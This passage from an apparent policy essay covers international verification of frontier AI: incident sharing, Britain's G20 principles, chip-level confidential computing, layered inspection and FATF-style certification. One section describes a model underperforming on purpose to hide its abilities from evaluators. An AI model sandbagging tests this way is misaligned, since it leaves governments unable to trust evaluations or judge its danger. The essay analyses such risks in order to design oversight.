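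None of this requires either country to admit an inspector. Such cooperation is shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms, because both governments would probably want warnings of a runaway AI agent anyway, but it may still be useful. If an agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would need to establish quickly that nobody had ordered it. Exchanging incident reports might also show each side whether it can trust the other's information, before either takes on a more demanding commitment.

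China's plans put more emphasis on international institutions. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, and an action plan that included sharing information about threats. Both plans stressed respect for national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing countries, and neither offered foreign inspectors a right to enter Chinese laboratories.

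Chinese developers already face official checks at home. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These checks largely cover content the government considers harmful, including political content, so they aren't a substitute for testing a model's hacking or biological skills. But they show that a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse an inspection its own government wanted, so foreign inspectors would mainly need the government's consent.

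Both governments therefore favour oversight that they control. China's support for a new international organisation is weak evidence that it would accept an adverse finding from one, since a government gives up far less by joining a forum than by opening a laboratory to inspectors.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will hold the presidency of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes the largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told senior members of Parliament that he wanted an international agreement on four principles. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript:

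- People stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong, and can intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI does good, and dangerous models stay out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham hopes to turn these standards into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which might let them judge a model without building a large testing team.

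Only the third principle would require inspection, but it doesn't yet specify who chooses the experts, what they may see, or what happens if they find a serious danger. Burnham's team worked out the principles hurriedly over the weekend before he spoke, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed much more work.

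Some people in the British government have a two-stage plan. Countries would first agree on technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. This order is realistic, but success in the first stage would be weak evidence that the second would follow, as with the early phases of Belfield's agency.

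Timing is also a problem. Burnham told members of Parliament that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late. Yet nobody expects a separate session on AI in Miami, and Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expects detailed discussions to begin only in 2027. A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty with inspection rights, given that the biological weapons negotiators worked for more than six years on a text that then failed.

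Britain could strengthen its case by requiring at home what it recommends abroad. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). It wants a regulator separate from UK AISI that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would leave ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A government without a regulator with these powers can hardly promise other states that developers in its territory will obey inspectors.

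Australia has gone further. On 10 November its government proposed requiring frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluations of their models and promptly report incidents to a new regulator, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee suggested embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Developers that train their models overseas could comply through the network of national AI institutes, so Australia wouldn't have to send inspectors abroad.

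That would still depend on the American government letting the evaluators see the models. Australia also has no frontier developer to protect, so it is asking for access to other countries' companies. The same is true of most of the 21 countries that called for international oversight in September. Their support could help pay for an inspectorate and give it legitimacy, but few of them would have to let it into a laboratory.

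### Military and intelligence models

Even a government that accepts inspection of its companies will probably want an exemption for its armed forces and spies. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

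Nuclear inspectors work under similar exceptions. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection to fuel a submarine, after making arrangements with the agency. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to accept inspections. The United States volunteered some of its civilian plants for inspection but excluded activities of direct importance to its national security.

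AI makes such an exception harder to limit, because an army can use nearly the same model as an office. A state might declare a model military shortly before an unwelcome test. A partial solution would be to inspect the general model before the armed forces adapt it, and exempt only the adapted version and its uses. Inspectors could then look for a tendency to disobey instructions without learning anything about targets or war plans. They would still miss a model that a defence ministry had trained entirely in secret.

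Trump and Xi have reached an understanding that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC. VOA notes that the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Compliance would also be difficult to inspect, because an officer who approved every recommendation from a machine within two seconds would be involved but wouldn't exercise much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to depend on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions must be left to people.

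### Who could afford to refuse

The United States could refuse inspection more easily than any other country. It has most of the leading developers, and its allies depend on their products and on American military protection. It can also veto any UN sanctions against itself. The British episode suggests that an ally denied access would negotiate politely to get it back. The United States would lose some trust by refusing, and perhaps a chance to inspect China in exchange, but no other country could easily force it to accept inspection.

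China is in a similar position, with its own developers, a very large domestic market and a Security Council veto. It needs advanced foreign chips more than the United States does, which gives other countries some influence over it. Years of American export controls haven't led it to admit foreign inspectors, though nobody has offered to lift the controls in return for inspections.

North Korea and Russia could refuse inspection because they are already under heavy sanctions, so threats of further isolation would have less effect. Neither is currently known to have a frontier AI developer, so their refusal would matter much less than an American or Chinese one unless they obtained a dangerous model from elsewhere.

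Britain, Australia and most other middle powers need access to models, chips or data centres that others control, and refusing inspection would put that access at risk. These countries also have the least for inspectors to find. An agreement could therefore start with many members and perfect compliance but cover few of the companies that train the most dangerous models.

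## How verification and market access could change the incentives

Better verification could let a state prove that it was keeping an agreement without revealing much else, so it would risk less by consenting to inspection. If it refused, trade rules could shut its companies out of foreign markets or cut off their supplies.

### Proof without disclosure

Suppose two rival governments agree that no new model may go on sale until it has passed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The developer won't share its weights with a foreign evaluator, which in turn won't share its test questions. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, can let them run the test without revealing either. Each side loads its encrypted material into a protected part of the chip, which decrypts it only for a program that both sides have approved. The program runs the test, and the chip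 signs a result that might be only "pass" or "fail". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that UK AISI has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The evaluator also needs to know that customers get the model it tested. The chip can calculate a hash of the model's weights during the test and again in ordinary use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Scher and Thiergart thought this was mostly solved in principle, but in late 2024, when they wrote, the protection on NVIDIA's H100 covered only one chip at a time, and a frontier model needs many. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced a system that extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips.

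The protection is much less certain to stop a government, because a state that controls a data centre has physical access to its servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack that lets anyone with such access extract a server's secret keys and fake the evidence that an NVIDIA chip is running in protected mode. The equipment costs less than $1,000.

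### Six layers of verification

A genuine test result is only part of what a rival would want to know. Baker and colleagues, who limit themselves to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, list four claims to check:

- The developer trained and ran its models as it declared.
- Those models have the required properties, such as a passed test.
- Known data centres aren't doing any large undeclared work.
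- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

| Layer | What it checks | What the inspected party has to accept | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features inside the chips** | Signed records of the code, data and models that each chip ran | Secure chips, perhaps in place of its existing ones | Versions on sale, but probably not secure enough |
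| **Network taps** | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices on its networks, and the keys to any encrypted traffic | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Sensors in its data centres, and repeats of some of its work on trusted computers | Several unsolved technical problems |
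| **Whistleblower programmes** | Anything that staff know to be false | Regular contact between its staff and the verifiers | Nearly ready |
| **Interviews** | Contradictions in what staff say | Questions to staff on agreed subjects | Nearly ready |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies, intercepts and hackers can find | Nothing, since it works without consent | Already in use |

Records made inside the chip are the most precise, but the verifier has to trust the chip, which may come from a factory in the country under inspection. Owners also usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so they would have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

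External devices avoid this problem, since the two sides can design and examine them together and attach them to existing chips. But they only let the verifier infer what the chips are doing. A data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days uses a million chip-days. If its declared work accounts for only 900,000 of them, the owner could have used 1,000 chips in secret for the whole period. If the sensors are accurate only to within 5 per cent, the owner could hide the work of 500 chips. This may not matter much at first, but better algorithms will let the owner do more with those 500 chips.

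The owner could also declare fake work to cover the gap, so the verifier would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the pieces were fake, 60 reruns would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one fake piece. A state might still design code and data that make fake work look genuine, and Baker and colleagues know of no complete defence against this.

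The layers of verification that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 100 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only ten people knew. As developers hand more of their research to AI, fewer people will have to keep a violation secret.

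### How one layer covers another

A state that wants to cheat will cheat on whichever of the four claims is hardest to check. Suppose that technical checks would expose a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time. The state would build the hidden data centre, so the whole system would have only a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

A second layer helps because the state has to get past both. If a whistleblower programme had a 30 per cent chance of exposing the site, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44. Adding foreign spies with the same chance would raise it to 0.61. Deterring the developer in the inspection game required a chance of detection of about 0.57. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a small team under constant surveillance could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies at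 the same time.

The layers can also reinforce each other. A state might build a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do this, and their staff could reveal it. Altering a chip's design would also involve engineers who could reveal the tampering.

Hidden sites are probably the hardest problem. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could plausibly spread a large training run over 20 such sites. They therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 factories. A chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location can also help show where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be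 more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that checks location in a similar way.

Most of this still needs years of development. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no work in early 2025. The largest grant programme they mention for 2024 was worth $4.1 million. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, so its designs are plausible but unproven.

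AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for new verification technology. Inspectors could work beside a company's staff, question them, examine the hardware and use AI to search the company's data, which would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace missing technology. But governments and companies resist this sort of access, and the Hugging Face investigators found AI searches of company records unreliable. Simple methods could work soon between parties willing to give inspectors extensive access, but a suspicious rival would probably insist on waiting for the technology.

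Even perfect verification technology would not persuade every state. It helps a state that wants to comply but fears spies or a cheating rival. But more discreet inspections would have threatened North Korea's secrets just as much. States may also fear that declared data centres would become targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but both had a deterrent that most states lack.

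### When the model doesn't cooperate

Verification can prove that the right test ran on the right model and that nobody leaked the questions, but the model may still have hidden what it can do. Scher and Thiergart concluded that proving a test had brought out a model's full ability, even if the developer or the model itself was underperforming on purpose, "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems." Two governments could therefore trust an authentic test result that understates what the model can do.

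An agreement could rely more on rules that inspectors can check without depending on the model's answers, such as a limit on the computing power used in training or a requirement to run a monitor. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that a country was using a far more capable model than the one it had submitted. Scher and Thiergart expect wide commercial use to be fairly visible, but a model used only for AI research or hacking could escape notice.

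Very capable models might also break the verification system. Current plans for protecting data centres treat about 1,000 skilled people with a $1 billion budget as the most serious threat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might one day use 100,000 AI agents as good as human experts. Software can be updated to meet this threat, but replacing millions of chips and sensors would take years. AI could also help the inspectors. The two sides might jointly build an AI evaluator, let it examine a model freely, and then delete everything it had learned except the verdict. But both sides would first have to trust the evaluator, so they would need a way to verify that too.

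### How a certificate gains force

Robert Trager (2026) sees little prospect of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now. In an article for *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he proposes a standards body that would judge whether governments regulate their own developers properly, without sending inspectors into companies. Trager and colleagues had set out the idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which called for certifying jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models.

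A body with no legal power could gain influence in the following way:

1. Several governments create it with a declaration at a summit, which is much quicker than a treaty.
2. It publishes standards. These might require outside evaluations, forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision.
3. It certifies countries whose laws meet the standards and names those whose laws don't.
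4. Members use their own trade laws to refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and to stop selling them chips, cloud computing and advanced models.
5. Developers in an uncertified country lose customers and supplies, and press their government to qualify.

In an invented example, a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit, and meeting the standards would cost it $1 billion a year. If the members' markets provide 5 per cent of its profit, leaving them would cost it $500 million a year, so it would have no reason to comply. If new members raise that share to 15 per cent, leaving would cost it $1.5 billion a year. It would then prefer to meet the standards and have its government adopt them.

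Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would apply the same pressure directly to companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could require tests and independent audits for entry to their combined markets. Applying the rule to products rather than countries would avoid penalising a careful developer for its government's failings. However, every importing country would need trustworthy evidence about every model, and few could gather it. Certifying countries instead leaves most of that work to the developer's own government, which may be reluctant to find fault.

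Trager later became less sure of the best approach. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether a regime built on verification would be more feasible than the alternatives they considered.

### What listing has done to countries

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" and the worst on a blacklist, and it tells members to apply extra checks to blacklisted countries. Many banks go further and stop doing business in listed countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to clear payments in dollars.

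In 2021, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated from data on 89 emerging and developing countries that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP, or $7.6 billion for an economy of $100 billion. Investors may already have other reasons to leave a country when it is listed. The researchers allowed for many of these, but some of the effect may still not be due to the list.

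Listing also leads countries to pass laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than others. In an April 2022 review of its own system, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Countries were much worse at applying the rules. About half had the laws and procedures needed to find out who really owned a company, but only 9 per cent did this effectively.

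Pakistan's time on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, seems to have affected prosecutions as well as laws. Courts had repeatedly released Hafiz Saeed, whom the United Nations had listed as a terrorist in 2008, but in February 2020, days before the FATF met to review Pakistan's progress, a court convicted him of financing terrorism. The timing suggests that the list influenced the conviction, though one prominent case doesn't show that the police were pursuing less famous offenders.

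Aviation is a clearer case. In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization publicly marked Thailand as a safety concern because its regulator wasn't certifying airlines properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's rating. Thailand replaced its regulator and made its airlines requalify for international flights. Airlines that hadn't requalified by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad, and the organisation removed the mark the next month. The new regulator was evidently refusing some airlines permission to fly, so the reform was more than a change on paper.

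Trager argues that compliance with his standards would be easy to check, since anyone can read a country's laws without sending inspectors to California. The FATF's results suggest that checking laws this way would mostly improve the laws themselves. FATF assessors therefore visit countries and interview officials and banks to see whether the rules work. Trager would also collect data from cloud companies and developers, which an AI body would need to tell whether a government was enforcing its rules. Some of the verification layers could supply this data.

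### The country that hosts the leading developers

The FATF and aviation regulators get much of their power from the United States, because banks need dollars and airlines want to land at American airports. An AI standards body that tried to discipline the United States would lack this support. The country has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, while China has 15 per cent and the EU has 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Members that refused American models might hurt their own businesses more than they hurt OpenAI. This also limits Altman's plan to use access to models as leverage.

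The FATF has been lenient with the United States. In 2016 it gave the country its lowest rating for rules on company ownership, but good marks in other areas kept the country off the grey list. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to disclose their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

American developers depend on foreign suppliers. Trager points out that the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials. Together these countries could stop the production of frontier chips. But Taiwan relies on American protection, so it seems unlikely to refuse to supply the United States for lacking a safety law. Trager expects both Washington and Beijing to join if enough of their trading partners do. Washington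 seems more likely to join if it helps write the standards than if other countries threaten it.

American aviation standards spread abroad partly because foreign airlines' insurers and partners demanded them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence*. If AI buyers came to trust American certificates in the same way, the United States might accept a common standard to sell more.

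The United States might also lose less by accepting tests than its officials fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change. The argument is weaker if spies or departing employees carry the ideas to China during the delay.

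This may not convince officials. *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, by Lee, the former head of a leading South Korean university, cites a Stanford index on which the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A lead in test scores is not the same as a lead in months, but a president who sees such a small lead will be less willing to wait.

### A country with its own chips and models

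China has already shown that it can cope with some loss of market access. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The article concludes that states can copy the form of nuclear inspections but not the leverage behind them. This slightly overstates the case, since China is still short of advanced chips, but each new threat of exclusion gives it another reason to make its own.

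Offering chips may therefore work better than withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers used their chips, they might sell to countries that now face a broad ban. China could get more computing power, American companies could get more revenue, and both governments could learn whether anyone was using the chips for a forbidden project. Exporters still couldn't verify how China used chips it made itself, and the offer would lose value as those chips improved.

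China can also offer other countries a different club. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in China and does not include the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A country that failed Trager's standards might turn to Chinese suppliers, and American policy could push it further in that direction. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* warns against denying American models to legitimate foreign customers along with strategic rivals. Exclusion works on a small country only if the other bloc won't take it in. North Korea and Iran, for example, have been blacklisted in finance but have found ways to keep trading, partly through China.

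### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A regulator can refuse a certificate to a company that sells the model as a service, but that doesn't stop a criminal from running a private copy and removing its safeguards. Adapting a published model may also take far fewer chips than the thousands that the verification layers would monitor.

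Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If the best closed model could break into hospital networks, hospitals would have about four months after its release before anyone could download an open model with a similar ability. Testing closed models would still provide useful early warning, because an evaluator that found the danger two months before release would give hospitals six months instead of four. Baker and colleagues see this early warning as the realistic purpose of verification, because no agreement can keep an ability rare forever as chips and algorithms improve.

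Market access gives regulators less influence over developers that give their models away. A company that earns nothing from downloads loses nothing when a country bans them, though it may care about its paid services there. The ban could hurt the country that imposes it more, if its businesses rely on the models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites an analyst who says Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses a Chinese open model for customer service.

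The most useful time to test an open model is therefore before its developer publishes it, and the developer's own government is best placed to require that. For many of the most widely used open models, that government is China's. Lee thinks Beijing has its own reason to act, since a model that could hack state institutions or spread disorder would threaten the stability it values most. If so, Beijing might require tests at home without accepting any foreign certificate, and other countries would have to decide how much to trust the results.
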